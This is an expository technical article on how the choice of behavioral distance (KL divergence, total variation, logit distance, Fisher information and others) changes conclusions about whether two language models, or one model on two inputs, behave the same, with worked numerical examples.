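# How the choice of behavioral distance shapes conclusions about whether AI models are equivalent

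## What it means to say that two models behave the same

Engineers often need to know whether two language models behave the same. For example, a company may have shrunk a model to fit cheaper hardware, a second provider may offer the same model from its own servers, or testers may have examined one version for safety while customers use another. Researchers ask a similar question about a single model when a user rewords a request. To answer these questions with a number, they compute a behavioral distance, which measures how differently two models, or one model on two inputs, respond. It depends only on outputs, not on the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. Two models can be identical by one distance and far apart by another, so the claim that they "behave the same" is not definite until someone specifies which distance to use and how small it has to be.

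### From a text to the next token

Language models handle text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a text, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. To compare models, we can treat each one as a function from a text to a next-token distribution.

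*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the vocabulary reduced to four words. After the text "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax converts these logits to probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08.

To produce a longer text, the software picks one token, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the result. Under greedy decoding it always picks the most probable token, here "all". Under sampling it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "the" comes up about a third of the time. The software controls how random the draw is by dividing every logit by a setting called temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the four probabilities become .59, .32, .07 and .02, and at 0.1 "all" has a probability of .95. As the temperature approaches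 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, so engineers call greedy decoding "temperature 0".

### Exact equality and closeness

In the strictest sense, two models behave the same if they give exactly the same output for every input. This is an equivalence relation, which means that every model is the same as itself, that if A is the same as B, then B is the same as A, and that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. The last property, called transitivity, allows people to sort models into groups whose members are interchangeable.

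Exact equality is hard to get even from one model. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which a large Qwen model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature 0. In theory all the answers should have matched, but there were 80 different ones. All thousand began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The answers differed because computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which a long list of numbers is added slightly affects the total, and that order varied with the number of requests the server was handling at once. Software that fixed the order made all thousand answers identical, but it was slower. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, a job that normally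 took 26 seconds took 42, even after some optimization.

Computer scientists who verify probabilistic systems faced the same difficulty much earlier. Desharnais (2025) explains in *ε-Distance via Lévy-Prokhorov Lifting* that exact equivalence may be too strict a requirement when a system's probabilities are only estimates. A common remedy is to define a distance between systems, where zero means they are equivalent, and to treat two systems as the same if their distance is within some threshold.

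If models count as the same whenever their difference is small enough, sameness may not be transitive. Poincaré's *Science and Hypothesis* gives the classic illustration, using weights held in the hand. People could not tell 10 grams from 11, or 11 grams from 12, but they could readily tell 10 from 12. The same can happen with models. Suppose models A, B and C answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question with probabilities .44, .48 and .52, and that differences of up to .05 count as "the same". A is then the same as B, and B is the same as C, but A and C differ by .08 and count as different. B and C also count as the same even though their more probable answers differ, so under greedy decoding B would answer "no" and C would answer "yes".

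The weaker guarantee is that A and C can be no further apart than the sum of the two steps. For one family of systems, Desharnais states that if the first system is within ε₁ of the second, and the second is within ε₂ of the third, then the first is within ε₁ + ε₂ of the third. This bound grows with every step, so twenty successive updates, each within .05 of the one before, could move a probability from 0 to 1. A developer can limit the drift by comparing every release with one fixed reference model, though two releases that are each within .05 of the reference may still be .10 apart.

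Whether steps add up in this way depends on the kind of measure. A metric is zero only between identical things, has the same value in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. A pseudometric differs only in that it can also be zero between things that are not identical. A divergence is zero between identical distributions and positive otherwise, but it may be asymmetric and may violate the triangle inequality. A distance computed from outputs can be at most a pseudometric on models, because two networks with different weights can produce identical outputs. KL divergence, the measure compression researchers report most often, does not obey the triangle inequality, so a chain of small KL values does not give the simple guarantee above.

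### Five choices inside every behavioral distance

To judge whether two models behave the same using a behavioral distance, an evaluator must choose what to observe, which formula to use to compare the observations, which inputs to test, how to combine the differences into one number, and what threshold counts as "the same". Evaluators often make these choices without listing them.

A tester can observe a model's logits, its probabilities, the token it chooses, its finished answer or a score for that answer, and each of these contains less information than the one before. The table uses the four-word example as the reference and compares three invented models with it on the same text, where the correct next word is assumed to be "your".

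| Logits for "all", "the", "your", "that" | Logits | Probabilities | Top token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2, 5.9, 5.1, 4.5 (each raised by 5) | differ | same | same | same |
| 2.4, 1.8, 0.2, −1.0 (each doubled) | differ | differ | same | same |
| 0.9, 1.2, 0.1, −0.5 (first two swapped) | differ | differ | differ | same |

Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities, because softmax cancels it. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (Wu and Xu, 2026) accounts for this by also reporting the range of the logit differences (the largest minus the smallest), which is zero for a constant shift. Doubling every logit is equivalent to halving the temperature, so it changes sampled text but not greedy text. Swapping the first two logits changes the top token from "all" to "the", but both are wrong, so the score stays at zero.

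*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of such measures for classifiers, similarly distinguishes performance scores, "hard" predictions (the chosen class) and "soft" predictions (the probabilities or scores behind it). *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares embeddings of answers, which are lists of numbers meant to capture meaning, so two differently worded answers can still be close together. Sometimes a provider returns only text, which limits what a tester can compare. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) shows that sampled tokens alone can require many more queries than full probabilities for an equally precise estimate.

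Different formulas can give different distances for the same observation. Total variation, for example, never exceeds 1, but KL divergence is infinite if the second model gives zero probability to a token that the first can produce.

Klabunde and colleagues warn that high similarity on one set of inputs does not establish similarity in general, because the set may consist of easy cases and inputs unlike the training data tend to amplify differences. Wu and Xu ran one Qwen model under nine software configurations and found that the top token changed mostly on prompts where the two leading tokens were nearly tied. A test set with few such prompts would have made the configurations look more alike than they were.

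Language models are harder to compare because their input at each step includes everything written so far. Once two models produce different tokens, they are continuing different texts, and any later difference between them is partly due to those texts. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, avoids this with teacher forcing, which scores both models on the same fixed text so that they have the same prefix at every position. This isolates the models well, but it doesn't show how an early difference affects the rest of a response. Felicio therefore distinguishes changes in the next-token distribution, the top token and the final answer, which an end-to-end accuracy test mixes together, and she leaves changes in the final answer outside her study.

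A behavioral distance then has to combine the differences from many positions and prompts into one number. If two models agree completely on 999 prompts and disagree completely on one, their average difference is 0.001 and their worst-case difference is 1. Per-token and whole-response figures can differ just as much. Desharnais compares a perfect message channel with one that fails with probability ε on each message. The ε-distance, which allows an error of ε at each step, puts the two channels ε apart. The Kantorovich behavioral distance, when it gives later steps full weight, puts them 1 apart, the largest value possible, because the chance that the faulty channel is still working after n messages is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks toward zero however small ε is. If ε is 0.01, that chance is 37% after 100 messages and below 1% after 500. Small differences can accumulate in the same way over a response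 of several hundred tokens. Felicio averages total variation over single tokens and Price and colleagues estimate it over whole responses, so their figures are not comparable even though both are called total variation.

It makes little sense to set the threshold for equivalence below the distance between a model and itself. When Wu and Xu ran prompts through the same model on the same graphics processor, first alone and then in a batch of 50, the top token changed on 1.0% of the prompts. Under a rule that allowed no changes, the model would not have counted as equivalent to itself. Above that floor, the right threshold depends on the use. Statisticians set it before the test and call it an equivalence margin.

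Wu and Xu propose writing most of these choices down in a "kernel contract", where a kernel is the program that executes the weights. Each clause specifies a metric, a threshold, the groups of inputs it covers, and the share of inputs that may exceed the threshold. For instance, a contract might require the mean KL divergence to stay within its limit in every group but allow larger divergences on a few individual prompts. Someone still has to choose the numbers, but readers can see how the contract defines "the same".

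### Two models on one input, or one model on two inputs

Comparing two models on the same inputs involves the same arithmetic as comparing one model on two inputs, since both apply a formula to two next-token distributions, but the results mean different things. A compressed copy ought to match its original, so the original is the standard. Two prompts have no such standard, so a tester must first decide whether they ought to get the same response. Questions about the capitals of France and Peru, for example, should get different answers.

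*Foundations of Stochastic Lexical Calculus* (2026) counts two texts as renderings of one record if a fixed procedure can recover that record from either of them. For example, a clinical note might read "temperature 39 C; oxygen falling" or give the same two facts in the opposite order. Both versions may encode the same record, yet a language model can assign different probabilities to what follows. The paper rejects definitions of sameness based on similar embeddings or on a language model giving both texts the same label. This is sensible because a test of whether a model treats equivalent texts alike would be circular if a model's own output were used to decide which texts were equivalent.

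### Capability and distance

A model's test score can rise, fall or stay the same when its answers change. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates capability metrics from distance metrics, a distinction that much later work uses. Capability metrics, such as accuracy, measure how good a model is. Distance metrics, such as KL divergence or the share of changed answers, measure how much it differs from a reference model. The paper mainly studies quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, accuracy changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers "flipped", meaning they went from correct to incorrect or the reverse.

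The gains and losses nearly cancelled, although one might expect a random disturbance to spoil right answers more easily than it repairs wrong ones. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between a model's two most probable options. The gap tends to be smaller when the model is wrong, so wrong answers change more often. On a four-option question, a changed wrong answer then has roughly a one-in-three chance or better of being right.

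In *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), the original Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, answers 49.6% of the test questions correctly. A copy with about 6.25 bits per weight scores 49.8%, so it is no worse by capability. But it chooses a different answer from an 8-bit copy on 15.8% of the questions. The 8-bit copy differs from the original on 5.0%, so part of the disagreement is rounding noise. The share of differing answers obeys the triangle inequality, so the smaller copy must differ from the original on between 10.8% and 20.8% of the questions. Even 10.8% is far more than the 0.2-point gap in accuracy would suggest.

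If a copy of a model changes 2% of its answers on a set of questions, its accuracy on that set can change by at most 2 points. Equal accuracy does not limit the number of changed answers in the same way. Two models that each get half the questions right might be right on the same half or on opposite halves. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) distinguishes these cases by measuring "correctness agreement", the share of questions that both models answer correctly. Accuracy can also stay the same when a model's probabilities change, because, as *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) points out, it depends only on the top prediction. For example, the probability of a correct answer could fall from .95 to .55 without affecting the score.

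Whether distance is the better measure depends on the purpose. If a copy corrects its original's mistakes, a distance metric counts the corrections as differences. Dutta and colleagues concede that accuracy alone might suffice when the intended use closely matches the benchmark. Someone choosing the stronger of two new models mostly needs to know how capable they are, but someone replacing a model inside a working system needs to know how many of its decisions will change, because stored outputs and regression tests depend on what the old model produced.

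## How KL divergence, total variation, logit distance and task scores disagree

The usual formulas for behavioral distance can rank the same models in opposite orders. Suppose a reference model, P, gives the next tokens A, B and C the probabilities below, and two other models, Q1 and Q2, assign slightly different probabilities after the same text.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
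| Q1 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Q2 | 0.5099 | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

Q1 reverses the order of the two most likely tokens, so greedy decoding produces B instead of A. In Q2, A is still the most likely token, but C is a hundred times less likely than in P. Each model moves about 1% of P's probability to other tokens.

### The formulas

Total variation (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

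TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The sum runs over all tokens x. TV also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one set of tokens. For Q1 the three differences are 0.01, 0.01 and 0, so TV is 0.010. For Q2 it is 0.0099.

KL divergence is an average log-ratio, weighted by the first distribution:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. From P to Q1, KL is 0.0002 nats, because both ratios are close to 1. From P to Q2, token C contributes 0.01 × ln 100, or 0.046, and token A contributes −0.010, for a total of 0.036. In the other direction, KL(Q2‖P) is 0.0095, because the weights come from Q2, which almost never produces C. Compression researchers usually put the reference model first. As Price and colleagues point out, the standard loss that developers minimize in training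 equals the KL divergence from the data to the model plus a constant.

Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the choice of direction. It compares P and Q with their midpoint, M = ½(P + Q), and averages the two divergences, KL(P‖M) and KL(Q‖M). The midpoint gives some probability to every token that either model can produce, so the result is finite and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69.

Hellinger distance, H, is also symmetric. Its square is 1 − Σ √(P(x)Q(x)), which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common. (Some authors use a version of H² that is twice as large.)

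Maximum divergence is the largest value of ln(P(x) / Q(x)) for any token. It belongs to the family of Rényi divergences, in which a parameter α sets how the formula weights the ratios. KL is the case α = 1, and maximum divergence is the limit as α grows without bound. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) uses Rényi divergences to track how sampling settings alter a model's distribution.

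*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) first centers each model's logits by subtracting their average, which removes any constant shift. On a single text, the logit distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two models' centered logits. Over many texts, it is the square root of the average of the squared single-text distances. Log-probabilities are logits plus a constant, so the three-token example has enough information to compute the distance.

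| Measure | Q1 | Q2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.0100 | 0.0099 |
| KL from P | 0.0002 | 0.036 |
| KL to P | 0.0002 | 0.0095 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.00005 | 0.0032 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.007 | 0.064 |
| Logit distance | 0.029 | 3.8 |
| Maximum divergence from P | 0.0202 | 4.6 |
| Maximum divergence to P | 0.0202 | 0.0196 |
| Top token | changed | same |

Q1 and Q2 are almost equally far from P by TV. By KL from P, Q2 is about 180 times as far away as Q1, and by logit distance about 130 times. Yet only Q2 leaves greedy output unchanged. Reversing the direction of maximum divergence makes Q2 the closer model, because no token became much more likely in Q2.

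### Amounts, ratios and rare tokens

Total variation depends only on how much probability moves. KL divergence and logit distance also depend on probability ratios, so they increase more when a rare token loses a given amount of probability than when a common token loses the same amount.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that this difference can affect training. PPO, a standard algorithm for training language models on rewards, limits each update by keeping the ratio of new to old probability for each sampled token within a range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. It therefore clips an update that raises a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, a ratio of 100, but allows one that lowers it from 0.99 to 0.80, a ratio of 0.81, even though the second moves about 19 times as much probability. TV is half the average of |ratio − 1| over tokens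 drawn from the old model, so PPO is effectively estimating that average from a single draw. Qi and colleagues replaced the ratio check with a more direct estimate of TV or KL. Their method trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model more stably than GRPO, a popular variant of PPO, and the resulting model scored higher on a set of competition mathematics problems.

The formulas also grow at different rates. If every logit changes by a small amount, doubling the changes roughly doubles TV and Hellinger distance but quadruples KL, as Felicio explains. Moving another 0.01 from A to B in Q1, for instance, raises TV from 0.01 to 0.02 and KL from 0.0002 to 0.0008. Wu and Xu observed the same pattern when they ran a Qwen model in two lower-precision number formats. The coarser format, BF16, put the model about eight times as far from the full-precision version as FP16 did by TV, but 50 to 70 times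 as far by KL. A developer who cuts KL to a quarter has therefore only about halved the change in probabilities. (For very small changes, the Fisher information matrix determines KL, as the next section explains.)

Because KL grows with the square of a small change, its average over many tokens depends on how the change is spread across them. Suppose one copy of a model, like Q1, differs from the original by a TV of 0.01 at every token, while another differs by 0.1 at one token in a hundred and is identical elsewhere. Both can have an average KL of about 0.0002, but the average TV is 0.01 for the first copy and 0.001 for the second.

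Logit distance gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight, however unlikely it is. Wu and Xu's Qwen model has 152,064 tokens. Suppose that after some text 100,000 of them have a combined probability of 0.001, and that a second model halves the probability of each. TV is then 0.0005 and KL about 0.0002, so someone reading sampled text would hardly ever see the difference, but the logit distance is about 128.

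### Distances as sets of tests

We can also compare the measures by which tests each one covers. A test is a function that gives every output a number, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An evaluator applies it by taking the gap between its averages under the two models. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) studies distances defined as the largest gap over a chosen set of functions. If the set is all functions with values between 0 and 1, the largest gap is TV.

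A task score depends on a single function of the model's output. If the task rewards only token B, P and Q2 both score 0.49, while Q1 scores 0.50. If it rewards only token C, P and Q1 both score 0.01, while Q2 scores 0.0001.

Since TV takes the worst case over all such functions, no score between 0 and 1 can change by more than TV when tokens are sampled. Wu and Xu state more generally that the average of a reward between −R and R can change by at most 2R times TV. Two models can still get the same score when the TV between them is large. For example, a model that never produced A, gave B its usual probability of 0.49 and gave C the remaining 0.51 would match P on the task that rewards B, but its TV from P would be 0.50.

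KL does not determine task scores either. Felicio compared two ways of pruning Gemma-3-4B (setting some of its weights to zero) at the same KL divergence of 0.10 nats on a set of school mathematics problems. Both methods changed about the same share of top tokens, but accuracy fell by 33.3 points with one and rose by 4.8 points with the other.

The guarantee from TV applies to sampled output. Under greedy decoding, P always produces A and Q1 always produces B, so a score that rewards A falls from 1 to 0 even though the TV between the underlying distributions is only 0.01. However, Felicio proves that the top token can change only if TV is at least half the probability gap between the reference model's top two tokens. This is because the old top token's loss and the new one's gain must add up to at least that gap, and neither can exceed TV. In the example the gap is 0.01, so a TV below 0.005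 would have ruled out a change.

Wu and Xu give a similar condition for logits. The top token cannot change if the reference model's lead in logits is greater than the range of the logit changes. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In Q2 the range is 4.6 and the lead is only 0.02, yet A stays on top because the large change affects C.

#### Restricting the set of tests

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) lies between TV and a single score, because it takes the largest gap over a restricted class of functions. The class is defined by a kernel, which here means a formula for how similar two outputs are, not a program that runs a model, as in Wu and Xu. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives a convenient form for estimating MMD from samples. The squared MMD is the average similarity between two outputs of the first model, plus the same average for the second model, minus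 twice the average similarity between an output of one and an output of the other.

The choice of kernel can change whether Q1 and Q2 are equally far from P. If the kernel gives identical tokens a similarity of 1 and different tokens 0, the MMD from P is 0.014 for both. If A and B are near-synonyms and the kernel gives them a similarity of 0.9, Q1's distance drops to 0.0045, because swapping one synonym for the other then adds little to the distance. Q2's distance stays at 0.014.

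*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applies MMD to whole completions. One of its kernels counts only exact matches, which amounts to a classical test of whether two sets of samples have the same frequencies. Another is related to the number of positions at which two completions differ. Long completions rarely match exactly, so the first kernel has few matches to count. The paper argues that kernels of the second kind can be more powerful with small samples, even though they cannot detect every difference.

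Unlike TV, KL cannot be written as the largest gap over a set of tests. Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved that, apart from a trivial case, TV is the only distance that is both such a gap and an average of some function of the probability ratio, as KL and Hellinger are. Turning a KL value into a limit on how much a score can change therefore requires an inequality.

### How often two models would disagree

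TV is also the lowest probability of disagreement that any coupling of two models can achieve, a standard result that Price and colleagues recall. A coupling draws outputs from the two models together, for instance with shared random numbers, without changing either model's own output probabilities.

The best coupling of P and Q1 uses the smaller of their two probabilities for each token, which is 0.49 for A, 0.49 for B and 0.01 for C. This overlap adds up to 0.99, so both models produce the same token with probability 0.99, drawn in proportion to these three values. In the remaining 0.01 of cases, P produces A and Q1 produces B. For P and Q2 the overlap is 0.9901, and in the other cases P produces C and Q2 produces A.

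Speculative decoding, a way of generating text faster, uses this fact. A fast model drafts tokens and a slower one accepts or rejects them. When the slower model samples its output, it accepts a drafted token with probability exactly one minus TV.

TV also limits how accurately anyone can tell which of two models produced a single output. If both models are equally likely to have produced it, the best possible guessing strategy is right (1 + TV)/2 of the time. For one token from P or Q1, that is 50.5%.

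### Converting one measure into another

Pinsker's inequality puts an upper limit on TV for a given KL:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q) / 2)

The upper limit on TV is 0.01005 for Q1, barely above the true value of 0.0100, and 0.135 for Q2, more than thirteen times the true value. Because TV is symmetric, an evaluator can put the KL divergence in either direction into the formula, and the smaller one lowers Q2's limit to 0.069.

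TV gives no upper bound on KL. Price and colleagues give the simplest example, in which an outcome has probability ε in one distribution and zero in the other. TV is ε, but KL from the first distribution to the second is infinite however small ε is.

Ordinary sampling settings produce the same situation. Top-p sampling, one of the methods that Dubois and colleagues study, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, sets the others to zero and rescales the rest. With p = 0.95, model P keeps A and B and loses C, giving probabilities of about 0.505, 0.495 and 0. The TV between the original and truncated versions is 0.01. KL is infinite from the original to the truncated version, but 0.01 in the other direction.

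Evaluators can avoid infinite values by replacing the zeros with a small number, but KL then depends on the number they choose. If C gets a probability of one in a million, KL from P is 0.08. If it gets one in a trillion, KL is 0.22. TV is 0.01 in both cases.

*Refined Pinsker's and reverse Pinsker's inequalities for probability distributions of different dimensions* (2022) gives a converse, an upper bound on KL, for models whose probability ratios stay within known limits. Wu and Xu prove similar bounds using limits on logits. If the logit changes have a range of s, then at temperature 1 TV is at most s/4 and KL is at most s²/8. These bounds are nearly exact for Q1, where s is 0.04, but for Q2 the KL bound is 2.7 and the TV bound is above 1. The bounds held in all 7,000 of Wu and Xu's comparisons on real prompts, but they were loose. Average TV was about 7% of the limit computed from the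 largest logit change, because the largest change is usually to a token that hardly ever appears.

Nielsen and colleagues show that the squared logit distance is at least twice the KL divergence, so a small logit distance guarantees a small KL. KL limits logit distance in turn only if both models give every token a probability of at least some floor τ. The squared logit distance is then at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times KL. With a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, the floor cannot be higher than 1/152,064, so the multiplier is at least 87 million. In practice, then, a small KL places almost no limit on logit distance, which matters when researchers want to infer something about two models' internals from their outputs.

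### From one token to a whole response

KL divergence is easy to extend from tokens to responses because it has a chain rule. The KL between two models' whole responses is the sum of the expected KL at each position. This is exact even though each token depends on the ones before it, but the prefixes have to be sampled from the first model. Multiplying a per-token average by the length therefore doesn't generally give the KL for whole responses if the average was measured on greedy output or human-written text.

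TV has no such rule. The TV between whole responses is at least the TV at the first token and at most the sum of the expected per-token values. To see how far apart these bounds can be, suppose that every token in a response is drawn independently with the probabilities of P, Q1 or Q2. Real text is not like this, but the assumption lets us compute the totals.

| Tokens | KL, P to Q1 | TV, P and Q1 | KL, P to Q2 | TV, P and Q2 |
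|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.010 | 0.036 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.025 | 0.36 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 3.6 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 36 | 0.997 |

Q1 and Q2 have the same TV from P on one token, but very different TVs from P after a hundred. A detector has to count how often A and B appear to tell Q1 from P, and a 1% difference in frequency is hard to distinguish from random variation. The evidence grows only with the square root of the response length. The detector can tell Q2 from P by checking whether C appears, since the chance of at least one C in 100 tokens is 63% under P and 1% under Q2. If an evaluator set a threshold of 0.05 for TV over the whole response, Q1 would count as equivalent to P for responses of up to nearly 40 tokens, and Q2 only up to 5.

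Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, proves that this ambiguity is unavoidable. He compares two cases of n independent draws, where each draw has a TV of 1/n. In the first, a coin that comes up heads with probability 1/n replaces a coin that never does, and the total TV is above 0.63 for every n. In the second, both coins are nearly fair, and the total TV is at most 1/√n. Any estimate based only on the per-token values must leave a gap of this size, which is a factor of around ten or less for 100 tokens but grows with length.

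Hellinger distance narrows the range. If H is the distance for one token, Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, give these limits for n independent tokens:

1 − (1 − H²)ⁿ ≤ TV ≤ √(1 − (1 − H²)²ⁿ)

At 100 tokens, they place Q1 between 0.005 and 0.10 and Q2 between 0.34 and 0.75, so the ranges no longer overlap. KL also separates the models, but Pinsker's inequality soon stops giving a useful bound on TV. For Q2 at 100 tokens, the KL of 3.6 gives an upper bound of 1.35, though TV cannot exceed 1. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, which *On f-Divergences* (2018) presents alongside Pinsker's, gives an upper bound of √(1 − e^(−KL)). This bound never exceeds 1 and is 0.987 here.

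Two models can have a low TV over whole responses and still often write different text when they share random numbers. If P and Q1 use the best coupling at each token separately, they agree 99% of the time at each step, so 63% of their 100-token responses differ somewhere. The whole-response TV of 0.08 is the disagreement rate under the best coupling of complete responses, which two models writing one token at a time have no simple way to carry out. The 63% figure is relevant to an engineer who needs identical stored outputs, while 0.08 is relevant to someone who only wants to know whether users could tell the models apart from one response.

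As responses get longer, TV approaches 1 for any fixed difference per token, so it stops distinguishing small differences from large ones. At 100,000 tokens, TV is above 0.99 for both Q1 and Q2, whereas KL is about 20 for one and 3,600 for the other. TV can reach high values much sooner in real comparisons. Price and colleagues measured a TV of 0.59 over 500 tokens between two serving programs running the same small model.

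## Fisher information and when two inputs count as the same

Changing one word of a prompt usually shifts a model's next-token distribution slightly. Fisher information is a matrix that gives, to second order, the KL divergence between the original distribution and the slightly shifted one. Researchers can use it to define a distance between two inputs based on how much the model's output changes, rather than how similar the words look.

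### From KL divergence to Fisher information

Write z for the list of logits, p for the probabilities that softmax makes from them, and A(z) for ln Σ e^(z_v), where the sum runs over all tokens v. The softmax formula then becomes ln p_v = z_v − A(z). Suppose the logits change by a small list of amounts u, which turns p into a new distribution p′. The KL divergence is then

KL(p‖p′) = A(z + u) − A(z) − Σ p_v u_v

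The rate at which A grows with any one logit is that token's probability. The first-order part of A(z + u) − A(z) is therefore Σ p_v u_v, and the last term cancels it. For small changes, the largest part left over comes from the second derivatives of A, which form the Fisher information matrix H:

KL(p‖p′) ≈ ½ uᵀHu, where H = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here diag(p) is the square matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ppᵀ has the product p_i p_j in row i and column j. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar proof. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) derives the same matrix from the textbook definition of Fisher information, the average product of the slopes of the log-probabilities.

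The product uᵀHu expands to Σ p_v u_v² − (Σ p_v u_v)², the variance of the logit change for a token drawn from p. Its square root, the standard deviation, is the Fisher length of the change. A constant shift in the logits has a Fisher length of zero because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

We can check the formula on the three-token example, where P gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. Q1 swaps the first two, so the logits of A and B each change by about 0.02. Half the variance of these changes is 0.0002, which matches the true KL. In Q2 the logit of C falls by 4.6, which is too large a change for a second-order approximation. The formula gives 0.105, but the true KL is 0.036.

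For small changes, Jensen-Shannon divergence and squared Hellinger distance are both about a quarter of KL, so all three rank the changes in the same order. Total variation can rank them differently, because it is about half the average absolute deviation of the logit changes, which their variance does not determine.

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, cites Chentsov's theorem to justify preferring the Fisher measure. According to the theorem, this measure is the only way, up to a choice of scale, to assign lengths to small changes in a distribution so that the lengths stay the same under every transformation that preserves statistical information. This is a good argument for using it to measure how easily one could detect a change from samples, but a weaker one for someone who wants a swap between synonymous tokens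 to count for little, because Fisher information ignores what tokens mean.

### When the model is nearly certain

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, with probabilities q and 1 − q, and let the gap be the first logit minus the second. The variance formula then reduces to q(1 − q) times the square of the change in the gap. The table shows the Fisher length per unit change in the gap, for small changes from four starting points.

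| Logit gap | Probability of the first token | Fisher length per unit of gap | Logit distance per unit of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.082 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0067 | 0.71 |

The same change in the logits has about 1/75 the Fisher length at a gap of 10 that it has at a gap of 0. Moving from a gap of 10 to a gap of 1,000 covers a Fisher length of only 0.013, summed along the path, but a logit distance of 700.

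This matters more in the other direction. Suppose a model is almost certain to begin its reply with a refusal, and someone edits the prompt step by step until the gap has fallen from 10 to 0, where refusing is as likely as not. The first half of that fall covers half the logit distance but only a tenth of the Fisher length. For a person reading sampled replies, the small figure is accurate, since the chance of a non-refusal has risen only from 0.005% to 0.7%. A tester who wants early warning that the refusal is weakening would do better to watch the logits. (The gradient of KL vanishes at its starting point for a related reason, which causes trouble for attribution methods.)

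### Pulling the measure back to the input

To compare inputs, researchers carry this measure back through the model. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and everything after that step is a smooth function of those numbers. Its Jacobian, J, is the matrix of slopes that shows how fast each logit changes with each input number. If the embeddings change by a small amount δ, the logits change by about Jδ. Putting Jδ in place of u gives

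KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀHJ

The matrix G is the pullback metric. It measures any small change in the input by how much the output distribution moves. For a modern vocabulary, J can have more than a billion entries, so in *Prompt Geometry*, Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) compute Jδ for one direction δ at a time, with a single pass of automatic differentiation, and never write out J itself.

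This example of G is adapted from *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (Benfenati and Marta, 2021). Suppose a model takes two numbers, x and y, as input and chooses between two tokens with a logit gap of y + x²/2. The gap's derivative is x with respect to x and 1 with respect to y, so G is q(1 − q) times the matrix with rows (x², x) and (x, 1). At x = 0, y = 0, the only nonzero entry is the one for y. A tiny change in y therefore changes the output there, while a tiny change in x has no effect to second order in KL.

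Directions with no effect in this sense make up the kernel of G. In the example, at least one such direction exists at every point because the input has two dimensions and the gap has only one. Language models have large kernels for a similar reason. The logits are computed from the final hidden state alone, which is a list of D numbers, so the rank of G (the number of independent directions that do affect the output) cannot exceed D. In Qwen3-0.6B, one of the models that Cavanagh and colleagues tested, each token's embedding has 1,024 numbers, and so does the final hidden state. A nine-token message has 9,216 input numbers, so at least 8,192 independent directions locally have no effect on the output.

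The kernel, meaning the set of tiny input changes that count as no change, is the same whether we measure the output with Fisher information or with the ordinary Euclidean distance between probabilities. Both are zero only when no probability changes. The choice between them does affect how far apart two inputs are.

### Why local blindness is not invariance

In the two-number example, moving from x = 0, y = 0 along the blind direction to x = 2, y = 0 raises the logit gap from 0 to 2 and the probability of the first token from .50 to .88. This happens because that direction is blind only at the starting point. At x = 2, the blind direction is the one in which y falls by 2 for each unit that x rises.

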